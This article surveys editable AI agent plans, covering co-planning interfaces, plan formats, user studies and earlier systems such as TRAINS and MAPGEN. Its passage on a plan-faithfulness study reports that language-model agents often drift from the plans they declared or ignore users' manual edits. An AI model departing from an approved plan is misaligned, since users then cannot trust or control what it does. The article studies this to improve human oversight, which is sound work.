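# Editing an AI agent's plan while it works: co-planning and co-tasking interfaces

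## What an editable agent plan is

An editable agent plan is a list or graph of an AI agent's steps that the user can see and edit, and the agent follows the edited version. The user can delete, move or rewrite a step, or take it over. Language-model agents gained such plans in research prototypes and commercial products from about 2024, mainly for programming, web browsing, literature research and spreadsheets. Researchers use the term co-planning when the user and the agent draft and revise the plan together, usually before the agent acts. In co-tasking, or co-execution, they carry out the plan together, and the user can pause the agent, correct it or take over steps. Both are features of mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine can act next on a shared task.

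### The agent and its plan

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or running a program, and feeds the results back to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as a memory, a computer interface and a web browser.

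Anthropic gives an example from Claude Code, its programming agent. When a user types "fix the failing tests", the model may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It uses each result to help choose its next action, and the user can interrupt at any point.

That loop doesn't require a written plan. In ReAct, a common design, the model chooses one action after another. But web agents that work this way tend to leave out critical steps and explore too little. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, tested whether a written plan helps. They took 381 tasks from WebArena, a sandbox of websites for testing agents, and had an agent without a planning module try each task 25 times, five times with each of five models. It failed every time on 158 tasks. They then had a model write a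 plan and gave it to the model that acted. These agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once.

That figure makes planning look somewhat better than it is. It pools dozens of combinations of models and plan formats, each with five tries per task, so some of the 45 successes may come from the extra attempts. The best single combination solved 10.7% of the hard tasks at least once in five tries.

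The models in that test were also not the newest, and newer models may have less need for a written list. Claude Code now provides its to-do-list tools by default only to older models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, because Anthropic says newer ones track multi-step work without a written list. If the same becomes true of other companies' models, the main reason to show a plan may be to help the user more than the model.

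### An illustration: a meeting in Leeds

The following task is an invented illustration. A user asks an agent to arrange a meeting for 12 people in Leeds on 14 May. The agent writes this plan:

1. Find three rooms.
2. Put their prices in a spreadsheet.
3. Book the cheapest and pay by card.
4. Write an invitation naming the room.
5. Send it.

The agent carries out steps 1 and 2. The user looks at what it found and rewrites step 3 as "hold the room nearest the station, without paying".

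At that moment steps 1 and 2 are the executed steps, and steps 3, 4 and 5 are the pending steps. Rewriting the line itself is a direct edit. If the user instead typed "don't pay yet, and I'd rather be near the station" into the chat, that would be a text instruction, a request in words that the model turns into a change of plan. If the user preferred to write the invitation personally, step 4 would need to be marked as the user's. The marks that assign each step to the agent or the user are the step assignment.

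The edit changes only one line, but it affects other steps in the plan. The spreadsheet lists prices but not distances from the station, which the agent now needs. Step 4 will name a room that nobody has paid for. The agent could replan, which means producing the rest of the plan afresh. Or it could attempt plan repair, changing only as much of the existing plan as the new situation requires, perhaps by adding a step that looks up the distances. Plan stability measures how much of the old plan remains in the new one. In many systems, an orchestrator handles replanning and repair. This component, usually a language model, makes the plan, tracks progress and assigns each step.

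### What the user sees

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a prototype plan mode for Microsoft Excel. A plan mode is a setting that lets the agent investigate and write a plan but not make changes until the user approves. In the prototype, the plan has its own pane above the chat and stays there while the agent works. The researchers instructed the agent to write at most seven one-sentence steps and leave out low-level detail. Each step's status changes from pending to in progress to done. The in-progress status is useful because one step often takes several edits to the sheet, and a half-built table would otherwise look like a mistake.

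The controls are beside the steps. Users can add, remove, reorder and rewrite steps in the pane, or ask for changes in the chat. They can also run the plan up to a chosen step. In the Leeds task, stopping after step 2 would let the user look at the rooms before any payment.

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft, arranges the same elements differently. Its agents browse the web, run code and handle files. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe how each plan step becomes a banner that holds the agent's actions for that step and folds up once the step is complete. The user can pause at any time, type a correction, or click in the agent's browser directly. Magentic-UI also has action guards, which make the agent wait for the user's approval before a sensitive action. In the Leeds plan, steps 3 and 5 are the obvious places for them.

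AMBIPOM, the system in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), shows the plan as a graph in which boxes are subtasks and arrows show which subtask needs another's output. In *Plover* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, the user can inspect, revise and approve the plan before and during execution. Changes based on the user's guidance appear as marked proposals, so the active plan never changes silently.

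### Progress lists, approvals and editable plans

A numbered list of steps on a screen can be any of three things, and users cannot easily tell which from its looks.

An agent's plan may be only a progress list, like the to-do list in Claude Code, which shows how the work is going. The agent adds an item as pending, sets it to in progress when work starts, marks it completed at the end, and deletes items it no longer needs. A user watching the Leeds task would see "book the cheapest and pay by card" change to in progress, and would have to interrupt the agent to object, because the user can't edit the list.

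An editable plan may be one that the user approves or sends back, as in Claude Code's plan mode. The agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, writes a plan, and then waits. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can then approve the plan and let a second model vet the agent's actions from then on, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning and say what to change. Approval changes the agent's permissions. Until then, the agent can't edit the user's source files, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions altogether. The user gives this kind of approval once, at the start. In the Leeds example, the user could refuse the plan because of the card payment, but could hardly ask for the room nearest the station before seeing which rooms there were.

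The list may instead be a fully editable plan, where changing the list changes what the agent does. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2026) builds such a plan into a document editor for scientists. The plan sits in the researcher's own notes, where they can edit and add steps, assign each step to themselves or the agent, correct the agent's output, and rerun a single step like a cell in a computational notebook. Planning and execution alternate, so a result from step 2 can prompt a new step 3. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which the Leeds edit works as the user intends.

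Products mix these arrangements. In Claude Code, a user can open the proposed plan in a text editor and change it before the agent proceeds. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a research plan that the user can modify before the research begins. After that, the plan is closer to a progress list, though the user can still interrupt to refine the focus.

Even when a product lets users edit a plan, an edit can change the text on the screen without changing what the agent does. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users edit the plan through chat or in a text file before they click to build, according to its *Plan Mode* documentation. One user of an October 2025 version corrected the file paths in a plan, but the agent kept placing documents under the old paths. In the forum thread *Models ignore manual plan edits*, Cursor replied that this was a known issue and that manual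 edits did not always sync. A user of a February 2026 version could clear the text of a to-do item but could not remove the item, and the agent carried out the cleared step anyway. The advice in that thread, *TODO items in the plan cannot be deleted*, was to send a message asking the model to skip the step. These two complaints don't show how common the fault was.

An agent may drift from the plan even after it receives the edit. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan, then passed it to an ordinary ReAct loop, which could read the plan but did not have to follow it. They counted a run as faithful if every checkable step happened in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between. On three of the four benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model. On WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%.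 Agents followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, at most 11% of runs with more than ten planned steps kept the order.

The three models in that study were not among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones may follow their plans more closely. The study's remedy was to have ordinary software, rather than the model, control the order of work. Task success on ALFWorld, a simulated household, rose from 0.48 to 0.92, though some of that gain may come from the executors' other features, since one executor tries several plans and keeps the best result. Magentic-UI takes a related approach, in which an orchestrator tracks the current step and advances only when it judges the step complete. The words "without paying" in the Leeds user's plan therefore bind the agent only if something outside the plan's text enforces them.

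### What co-planning might gain, and what it costs

Co-planning moves effort to the front. The user spends time on the plan in the hope of spending less on corrections and of getting a better result. Mozannar and colleagues give four ways in which this might pay off, and they word them as hypotheses:

1. It may resolve ambiguity. A request can leave something open, and a plan exposes the gap before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong reading. The Leeds request does not mention a budget, and step 3 shows that the agent has taken cheapness to be what matters.
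2. It may bring in what the user knows. Their example is a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The task was clear enough. The agent lacked a fact about how to do it.
3. It may draw on the user's ability to plan, which in some domains exceeds the agent's.
4. It may give oversight. A user who has seen and agreed to the steps can watch the agent less closely while it works.

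These need separate tests. Researchers who find better results after users edit their plans cannot tell the first three apart unless they record what the edits contained. For the first, a clarifying question is a simpler alternative because it can also settle an ambiguity. Magentic-UI's orchestrator asks one before showing any plan if the request seems unclear. The third depends most on when the study was done, because agents keep getting better at planning. The fourth assumes that the agent follows the plan, which Oota and colleagues found to be far from certain.

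Editable plans also require extra work up front. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* acknowledges this but expects faster execution and a better chance of success to make up for it. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, 24 people each did one spreadsheet task with plan mode and one without. They averaged 10.4 minutes and 5.3 turns of conversation with plan mode, compared with 8.8 minutes and 3.6 turns without it, even though they spent fewer turns correcting the finished sheet. The tasks were short, taking the typical user about 15 minutes at most. The results might differ for a two-hour task, where reading the plan would take up a smaller share of the time.

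An agent that needs approval does nothing until it gets it, so a user who steps away may return to a finished plan but no work on the task itself. However, Feng and colleagues cite earlier research in which user involvement during execution improved the agent's performance but imposed a high cognitive load.

The hardest problem to see is users approving plans without reading them. In the spreadsheet study, 14 of the 24 participants made no change to the first plan, and only two ever edited the plan by hand. Some of those plans were probably fine. But Kumar and colleagues also raise automation bias, the tendency to go along with what an automated system proposes, as a reason the finished sheets may have followed the agent's priorities more than the users'. The interface can make it very easy to approve a plan carelessly. In Claude Code's terminal, Shift+Tab normally switches between modes,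 but at the approval prompt it approves the plan.

A user in Leeds who accepts the original five steps without reading them has agreed to a card payment. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can restore files it has changed but cannot reverse its actions on remote systems. A payment to a venue is one such action. An action guard would prompt the user for approval again just before the payment, but by then the user may be in the habit of clicking yes.

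## Earlier systems in which people and planners shared a plan

People and programs worked on shared plans long before language-model agents. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Rochester built TRAINS and then TRIPS, programs that planned transport in conversation with a user. From 2004, NASA used MAPGEN to plan each day's work for two Mars rovers. All three had formal models, which described the possible actions and the rules on them in a form that a program could check by calculation. When a user changed the plan, the software could check whether the new version was possible, within the limits of its model.

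### TRAINS: planning routes by talking

The Rochester group began by recording people planning with each other. Ferguson, who worked on the project, reports 98 dialogues by 34 speakers, totaling 6.5 hours. These conversations were complex, so the group built a program that handled simpler language and solved problems less well than a human partner.

*Robust Understanding in a Dialogue System* (Allen, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes TRAINS-95, the version that the researchers tested on newcomers. The screen showed a map of North American cities, the lines between them and a few trains. The user had a list of cities that needed trains and had to find the most efficient set of routes. The researchers deliberately made the route planner weak so that the user would have to take part. It could not find a route of more than four hops unless the user named a city on the way, and it chose at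 random among the routes it did find.

In one session, the user began by asking to take a train from Detroit to Washington. The speech recogniser garbled "take a train" into "see contain". The program discarded the part it could not interpret, kept "from Detroit to Washington", checked that there was a train in Detroit and treated the phrase as a new goal. Its planner found no route because the cities are more than four hops apart, so it asked the user to suggest one. The user suggested going through Toledo and Pittsburgh. The program drew that route and warned that high winds at Scranton and Baltimore would add five hours.

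The user then said no and asked to go via Cincinnati. The recogniser turned "no" into "now" and lost "Cincinnati", so the rejection looked like approval followed by another request for a train from Detroit to Washington. The request could not be an extension of the train's route, because the train had already left Detroit in the plan, and no other train was there. But the train had started in Detroit, so the program treated the request as a correction. The garbled words gave no new condition, so the program assumed that the user wanted to avoid the two delayed cities it had just mentioned, and planned a route around them. The user accepted the new route and gave up on Cincinnati.

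Here the system kept the conversation going by using its model of the trains to rule out an impossible reading of the user's words, but the model was not enough to work out what the user had wanted.

When a request was ambiguous, TRAINS-95 generally acted on one interpretation instead of asking a question. Allen and colleagues argued that correcting a poor plan is usually easier than repeatedly explaining a perfect one, but they had not tested this and planned to do so in later systems. An agent that drafts a plan from a vague request and leaves the user to fix it relies on the same assumption.

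In the evaluation, 16 computer science undergraduates who had never used the system watched a 2.4-minute tutorial, practised for a few minutes and attempted five routing tasks each. They alternated between speech and keyboard for the first four tasks and could choose either for the last, and 12 chose speech. Tasks took 68% as long with speech as with the keyboard, and the routes were of similar quality, even though the speech recogniser got about 30% of words wrong.

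Seven of the 80 attempts failed, all of them among the 44 that used speech. In three of the failures, the user misread what the program had done and stopped, believing that the plan was complete. In the other four, the program took the user's rejection of a route as acceptance and treated the user's corrections as extensions, which sent the train past its destination. In all seven, the user and the program had different ideas of what they had agreed, although both used the same map.

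The experiment compared two ways of communicating with TRAINS-95, so it showed that beginners could plan with the system, but not whether they planned better with it than alone. Allen and colleagues called their work a very preliminary first step and conceded that the system's success might owe much to methods that worked only for train routes.

### TRIPS: comparing options before changing the plan

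The successor, TRIPS, had harder problems to solve. In *The Pacifica Domain*, Ferguson and Allen describe a typical one, in which a human manager has to evacuate the population of the island of Pacifica to one of its cities as a hurricane approaches, using trucks and helicopters, within limits such as time, cost and weather. The researchers could make the task hard enough that people would struggle with it and TRIPS could not solve it alone.

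In a University of Rochester transcript of a session with the 1997 version, the user first finds out which people and vehicles are available. The speech recogniser initially transcribes "where are the people" as "clear the people". The program then lists seven groups of people in four places, and two trucks and a helicopter in a fifth. The user begins to assign a truck only after that.

The University of Rochester's *A Comparison of TRAINS and TRIPS* lists what the newer system, TRIPS, added. TRAINS had only a map, to which TRIPS added a timeline modelled on video-editing software, a format that suits plans in which several vehicles move at once. The user could also ask "What if we used a helicopter instead?" and compare the options. A simulator ran a plan many times with chance events, collected statistics on the outcomes, and identified the events that most affected success or failure so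 that TRIPS could report them to the user.

A what-if question, unlike an edit, lets the user look at the alternative before giving up the current plan. In the Leeds example, the user could ask what the plan would look like with the room nearest the station, then choose between the two versions. A language model can easily write out both versions, but it usually has no simulator to run them in, so the user would be comparing two descriptions.

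The Rochester comparison lists features but doesn't measure how well people planned with them. Ferguson and Allen (1999) describe demonstrations in which visitors tried TRIPS with only basic guidance, which suggests that it was usable but gives little evidence about the quality of the plans.

### MAPGEN: planning a rover's day

Professionals used MAPGEN to plan the work of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, under a deadline and with expensive equipment at stake. The rovers landed in January 2004. A signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to a rover and back, so nobody could steer one in real time. Instead, the team on Earth sent a plan for a whole Martian day.

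*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how a rover mission team made its plans. Early in the mission, the team had 19.5 hours from receiving a rover's data to sending new commands. Scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its capacity would be wasted. A specialist, the Tactical Activity Planner, used MAPGEN to turn the requests into a schedule that respected the rover's energy limits and safety rules. The specialist then presented the schedule at a meeting and had to be able to defend it against objections from scientists and engineers.

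NASA already had an editor for such plans, APGEN. An operator placed the activities, asked APGEN to check for broken rules, and then fixed each violation by hand (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, 2003, *MAPGEN Planner*). MAPGEN combined APGEN with an automated planner, EUROPA, which enforced the rules during editing. If a picture had to be taken between 10:10 and 10:30, the operator could not drag it past 10:30.

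EUROPA treated the start and end times of each activity as variables and the rules as limits on the gaps between them. It combined these limits to calculate the earliest and latest time for each variable that still left a valid schedule for everything else. This structure is a simple temporal network, which a computer can solve quickly.

Suppose a rover must photograph the sky three times between 10:00 and 15:00, with at least 30 minutes between pictures. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the times of the pictures, and each picture takes no time, the rules are *b* − *a* ≥ 30 minutes, *c* − *b* ≥ 30 minutes, *a* ≥ 10:00 and *c* ≤ 15:00. Picture 1 can't be later than 14:00, because two 30-minute gaps have to fit before 15:00. The table gives the schedule before and after the operator drags picture 1.

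| Picture | Possible times | Before | Operator drags picture 1 to 11:45 | Operator drags picture 1 as late as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00–14:00 | 10:00 | 11:45 | 14:00 |
| 2 | 10:30–14:30 | 12:00 | 12:15 | 14:30 |
| 3 | 11:00–15:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 |

Bresina and colleagues describe a constrained move, in which the operator decides where one activity goes and the software moves others only where the rules require it.

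Some rules do not fit this scheme directly. For instance, the rover must not move its arm while driving, but either activity may come first. In such cases the planner chose an order, and an ordinary drag kept that order by pushing the other activity along ahead of the dragged one. To swap the two, the operator used a "super-move", which suspended the planner's ordering choices until the move was over.

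Operators could also hand over more of the work. Requests that were not yet in the plan waited in a holding area, the "hopper", and MAPGEN offered three commands for scheduling them:

- "Plan all" left everything to the automated search.
- "Plan selected goals" added the requests that the operator picked to the plan already in place.
- "Place selected goals" added one activity as near as possible to a time that the operator chose.

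The search had to return control quickly, so it did not explore every possibility. When an activity took more effort to fit in than its priority justified, the planner left it out.

Operators rarely used "plan all", although it did what it was built to do and fitted in nearly as many observations as possible. Its plans tended to lack a structure that the operator could explain at the approval meeting. They also often did worse on preferences missing from the model, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing. Bresina and colleagues thought it infeasible to encode all such knowledge. Early tests had already shown that operators under time pressure found a wholly automatic plan too hard to analyse.

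Most operators preferred to add a few observations at a time. Repeating "plan selected goals" led to much the same result as "plan all", so the advantage was mainly that operators understood the plan better. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, in case time ran out.

Adding observations gradually only works if each addition leaves the rest of the plan recognisable. In the invented case, once the operator has moved picture 1 to 11:45, the planner could legally put picture 2 at 13:00. It puts it at 12:15 instead, the closest valid time to its previous slot at 12:00. MAPGEN kept a reference schedule, a running record of where activities had been, and looked for a valid plan that departed from it as little as possible. Bresina and colleagues considered this the key to making the automation feel natural and unobtrusive. The reference schedule did not have to satisfy the rules,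 so an operator could sketch a rough plan and have MAPGEN turn it into a similar valid one. In today's terms, MAPGEN did plan repair and treated plan stability as a goal.

### What use on the mission showed

Mission staff estimated that MAPGEN had increased the science from the rovers by 20% to 40%, according to an announcement carried by SpaceNews. The tool's own developers passed on this estimate, and it is hard to check because the mission had no comparable rover whose team planned without MAPGEN.

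*A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) reports that activity planning for one Martian day took up to four hours at first. By 2009, after five years of operations, the team often planned as many as three days in less than 45 minutes. Much of the improvement came from outside MAPGEN. Staff had learned which features recurred in most plans and built them into a spreadsheet template, which gave the scientists a realistic idea of how much they could ask for. The MAPGEN stage then consisted mostly of inspecting the plan.

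The rules that made small changes easy also made large ones hard. The team could easily slide an observation earlier to fill a gap, but moving it to another Martian day broke constraints they had already entered, and they did not have time to undo those. Barrett and colleagues report that this is why people rarely asked for such changes. The small number of these edits could be mistaken for a lack of demand.

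Bresina and colleagues list other features that users wanted and MAPGEN lacked. One was a way to protect part of a plan from automatic changes. Users also sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they worked on something else, but MAPGEN kept the plan consistent at all times. Scientists could require a measurement between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't say that they would prefer it near noon.

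MAPGEN's developers thought the clearest lesson was that operators needed to know why the software could not fit an activity in or move it further. The software could list the conflicting constraints, but during planning the list could run to hundreds of items, which may be too many to help an operator in a hurry. At that stage only the developers used the lists, to debug the system. They were working on ways to shorten them, and typically cut them by a factor of ten on examples from the mission.

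Bresina and Morris (2007) report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of M-SLICE, the ground system planned for NASA's Mars Science Laboratory mission, which landed the rover Curiosity in 2012.

### Horvitz's principles

MAPGEN's operators told it their goals, but many programs have to guess what their users want. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed twelve principles for combining automation with interfaces that users control directly. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an email, guessed whether the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and filled in a calendar entry that the user could edit before saving.

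Several of the principles apply to plans. Designers should assume that users will often want to complete or refine what the program produces. Programs should ask about important uncertainties, but consider whether the question would bother the user needlessly. Users should be able to start and stop the automation easily. When a program is unsure, it should do less and get it right. LookOut, for example, opened the relevant week of the calendar if it could not identify a day and time. An agent planning the Leeds meeting could similarly write "choose a room with the user" instead of "book the cheapest".

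Horvitz also set out when a program should act without asking. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *B* the benefit to the user if the program takes a wanted action, and *L* the harm if it takes an unwanted one. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or when *p* exceeds *L* / (*L* + *B*).

Suppose *B* is 0.6 and *L* is 0.8. The program should act only if it is more than 57% sure. If the designers make a wrong guess easier to dismiss or correct and *L* falls to 0.2, the threshold drops to 25%. This is a reason to make plans editable, since the program can draft a plan when it is less sure if the user can easily fix the draft. The argument fails for a step that the user cannot undo, such as the card payment in Leeds, and it assumes that the user notices the mistake.

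### Formal models and language models

An agent built on a language model also guesses at what the user wants, but it usually has no formal model to check the resulting plan against. TRAINS-95 could detect that there was no second train in Detroit, and MAPGEN could stop a user from dragging an activity past its last valid minute. In the Leeds plan, only the wording shows that the invitation depends on the booking. A constraint-based planner with a rule linking the two steps would stop the user from moving "send it" above "write an invitation", but a simple list editor would allow it. A capable model will probably spot the problem when it reads the list, but it has to judge the order afresh each time, with no guarantee of getting it right.

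Formal models were expensive and narrow, however. MAPGEN took three years and $3.25 million to develop, according to the announcement in SpaceNews, even though it combined two existing planners. Barrett and colleagues describe staff adding commands by hand for matters that MAPGEN did not represent. A language-model agent can accept an instruction such as "hold the room nearest the station, without paying" without a formal description of rooms, stations or payments.

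Some recent designs, such as the software that Oota and colleagues put in charge of the order of work, restore a little of the older checking. With a dependency graph such as AMBIPOM's, a program can also detect that an edit has put a step too early, but not that the room nearest the station is too small for 12 people.

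## How a plan is written so that a person can edit it and an agent can run it

The user must understand an editable plan well enough to change it, and the agent must be able to turn the changed version into actions. Sentences suit the user, but software can interpret them only with a language model. Without one, it needs fields, which are labelled slots such as "agent" or "input" that each hold one kind of content. The plan formats that agents have used since 2024 differ mainly in how much of the plan they put into fields.

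### Text files

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor write their plans in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. The user can change anything in the file, including the background and the reasons for a step. The agent reads the edited text like any other instruction.

Software can do little with such a file beyond displaying it and comparing versions. It can't detect when a step has lost something it needs, and it can't identify where one step ends unless the file follows a fixed layout. Feng and colleagues suggest a stricter format for programming, a notebook in which each cell holds the Markdown instructions for one step. The cells would clearly separate the steps, but this is only a proposal.

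### A list of steps

In Magentic-UI, a plan is a list in which every step has three fields: the name of the agent that will do it, a title and the details. In this format, the first step of the Leeds plan might be:

- **Agent:** WebSurfer (the agent that operates the browser)
- **Title:** Find three rooms
- **Details:** Search for meeting rooms in Leeds that seat 12 and are free on 14 May. Note the address and price of each.

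A plan's details show the user what the agent has assumed, for example that the room must seat all 12 people. Software can check the agent's name against a list, but the orchestrator has to interpret the rest, which is in ordinary language. Magentic-UI can save a plan and reuse it as a guide, for example by using the plan for a report on recent papers about one topic to write a report on another.

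Mozannar and colleagues chose sentences over the obvious alternative, a computer program. In Python, the Leeds booking might look like this:

```python
for room in sorted(rooms, key=lambda r: r.price):
    if book(room):
        break
```

The program tries the rooms in order of price until a booking succeeds, but the five-step plan doesn't cover the case where the cheapest room has gone. Mozannar and colleagues accept that sentences make a plan less flexible, but they think users would find a program harder to understand. One participant in their study said the code the agent wrote could overwhelm people without a computer science background. A user could instead add "if the cheapest has gone, book the next" to step 3. Anyone can read that, but it works only if the agent interprets it correctly.

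### One step, one action

A plan can look complete and still not run as the user expects, because the user can't see how the agent turns steps into actions. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran into this problem in *Plan-Then-Execute*, a study of 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The plans had up to three levels, numbered 1, 1.1 and 1.1.1. The agent turned each top-level step into exactly one action, such as booking a flight, and took details such as the date and the cities from the steps below it.

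In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars for euros. The plan had 15 numbered lines but only two top-level steps, one for logging in and one for both trades. The agent logged in and bought the 10,000 euros but never sold the dollars.

Most people would read that plan as complete, because it mentions both trades. To correct it, the user had to split the step in two. The researchers had explained the format in a tutorial and supplied a button for splitting steps, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result. Nobody who had to accept the plan unchanged got it right. Some of them could correct each action as the agent worked, but they couldn't add the missing step.

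The opposite mismatch also caused trouble in a run that He and colleagues describe. The plan for booking a television repair ended with a top-level step for notifying the user. None of the agent's available actions fitted that step, and the agent sent the repair request a second time.

Across the study, plans that broke the one-action rule or left out part of the task led to a correct result 1.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the best plans. The 1.8% figure probably comes mostly from the currency task, since it was the only one of the six whose original plan scored that badly. Even the best plans failed a third of the time, usually because the agent got an action's details wrong or couldn't produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and current models should make fewer of these mistakes.

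Magentic-UI avoids the lost trade because its orchestrator can issue several instructions for one step before it moves on. But a user can't tell from the plan which actions a step will lead to, or how many. He et al. suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step while the user is still editing. In the currency task, this would have shown the user one purchase and no sale.

### Steps with editable results

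Cocoa's steps are lines in a bulleted list, so their wording is as loose as Magentic-UI's. The stricter part is the result of each step, which belongs to one of five types:

| Output type | What the user sees and can change |
|---|---|
| Papers, authors and topics | Cards from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, which the user can delete or add to by searching |
| Entities | A list of short items, such as search queries or research questions, in small editable boxes |
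| Text | An editable text box |

The user can therefore correct what a step found without rewriting the step. In the Leeds task, step 1 might produce three cards, one for each room. If the user knew that one of the rooms had no lift, they could delete its card, and step 2 would list the prices of the other two. With a plain list, the user would have to describe the correction in words and hope that the agent applied it in the right place.

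Types also make some broken plans easier to spot. Feng and colleagues give the example of a step that produces a few starting papers, followed by a step that searches for related ones. If the user rewrites the first step to produce a list of authors instead, the search has no papers to start from. Cocoa detects this kind of break and writes new steps to follow the edited one.

A Cocoa plan doesn't show which earlier results a step uses. All the steps draw on a shared pool of context, and three of the seven researchers who used Cocoa for a week wanted to see what each step took from it. Cocoa also makes users run all the steps in order, even unrelated ones, because a step may rely on earlier results.

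### The Leeds plan as a graph

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* describes AMBIPOM, which represents a plan as a graph. Each box holds a task, the one agent that will do it, the task's named inputs with any values already known, and its named outputs. Each arrow joins a particular output of one step to a particular input of another. A valid plan has no loops or unconnected boxes, and it ends in a single final step.

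The Leeds plan as a list is:

1. Find three rooms.
2. Put their prices in a spreadsheet.
3. Book the cheapest and pay by card.
4. Write an invitation naming the room.
5. Send it.

As a graph, the same plan has five boxes and these arrows:

| Arrow | What it carries | Trace of it in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | The three rooms | "their" |
| 1 → 3 | How to book each room | None |
| 2 → 3 | The prices | "the cheapest" |
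| 3 → 4 | The name of the booked room | "the room" |
| 4 → 5 | The invitation | "it" |

In the list, small words link the steps as the arrows do, but these words make sense only in their original positions. AMBIPOM rules out such wording by telling the model that writes its plans, three times, that a task description must not mention any other step.

Suppose the user wants the invitation ready early and swaps steps 3 and 4. The list now has the agent write an invitation naming the room, then book the cheapest room, then "send it". The list still reads smoothly, but the agent now writes the invitation before it has booked a room. It might name the cheapest room in the spreadsheet, which would be right unless somebody else booked that room first. "Send it" now follows the payment for the room, so the agent has to work out that "it" still means the invitation.

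In the graph, the arrows set the order of the steps, so moving a box on the screen does not change it. To put the invitation first, the user would have to delete the arrow from step 3 to step 4. Step 4 would then have an input called "booked room" with no source, and software could warn the user without understanding anything about meetings. The AMBIPOM paper recommends warnings of this kind for future systems. The same check would reveal a problem that the list does not show, which is that step 5 needs the guests' addresses but neither the request nor any step supplies them.

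The user could get what they want by splitting step 3 of the graph into two boxes, one for choosing a room and one for booking it. Drafting the invitation would then depend only on the choice of room, so the agent could draft it while the booking went through. An arrow from the booking to step 5 would stop the agent from sending the invitation before the room was booked. A numbered list can't represent two steps that may happen in either order or at the same time.

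These checks find missing connections but not bad instructions. AMBIPOM's developers took plans that solved school-level maths problems correctly, damaged each one, and asked a model to repair the damaged part from a written instruction. Software then checked whether the repaired part still fitted the rest of the plan. Across all their tests, which included other kinds of question, 28 of 1,150 repairs failed this check. But among the maths plans that passed, only about 55% gave the right answer when the agents ran them.

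### Plan length and wording

The same plan can be written as two steps or ten, and the number of steps affects what a user can edit as much as the format does. When Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI without users on three sets of test tasks, the median plan had two steps. The longest had five steps on WebVoyager, which tests browsing on real websites, and nine on the other two sets, GAIA and AssistantBench. These tests date from spring 2025, and plans from newer models may differ.

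A two-step version of the Leeds plan might be "find three rooms and book the cheapest" and "write and send the invitation". It is quick to read, but the user can't delete the booking or pause before it without rewriting the first step, because that step also includes the search. Five of the 12 people in Magentic-UI's user study complained that its plans were wordy and packed several ideas into one step.

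Adding more lines doesn't necessarily help. The currency plan had 15 lines and still put two trades into one step, and one participant in that study called the plans "far, far too detailed". It is better to divide a plan wherever the user might want to look at a result or refuse an action. In the Leeds example, the plan would break after the search and again before the payment.

The right length also depends on the task. Feng and colleagues based the length of Cocoa's plans, usually five or six steps, on plans they asked nine doctoral students to write for their own research questions. They cut this to about three steps in their lab study to fit the time available. Participants liked having a full plan for a literature review, where the steps are predictable. When brainstorming, a few preferred to plan one step at a time, because they couldn't know what to do next until they had seen the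 result of the previous one.

### Easier to check, harder to read

A more exact format lets software check more after an edit, but it also gives the user more to read and keep consistent. A line in a Markdown file is only a sentence, while a box in AMBIPOM also has an agent, inputs, outputs and a status. A user who adds a step to an AMBIPOM plan by hand has to connect it to the others.

The 13 people who tried AMBIPOM rated editing the graph by hand lowest for ease of changing a plan, at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for asking in words. All of them used language models at least daily and worked at the same research lab, so other users might find the graph harder. The ratings don't show how much easier a list would have been, because both are for ways of editing a graph. None of these studies gave people the same plan in two formats, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

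One way to soften it is to show the user less than the software stores. Mozannar and colleagues note that the user's version of a plan can differ from the agent's, as long as the user's edits carry over, although Magentic-UI uses one version for both. An agent could show the Leeds plan as five short lines and display an arrow only when an edit breaks it. A user who swapped steps 3 and 4 would see a message that the invitation needs the name of a booked room. But a language model would probably have to work out the arrows from the sentences, and if it missed that one, the software would accept the swap without warning the user.

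## Editing by hand, by instruction, or part by part

Besides retyping a step or asking for a change in the chat, a user can sometimes select a few steps and ask for a change to those alone. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* sorts edits like these by three properties:

- Mode: the user makes a direct edit or gives a text instruction.
- Scope: the edit covers the whole plan or only a part that the user has selected.
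- Level: a low-level edit makes one change, such as deleting or rewording a step. A high-level edit makes several at once, by merging steps or splitting one.

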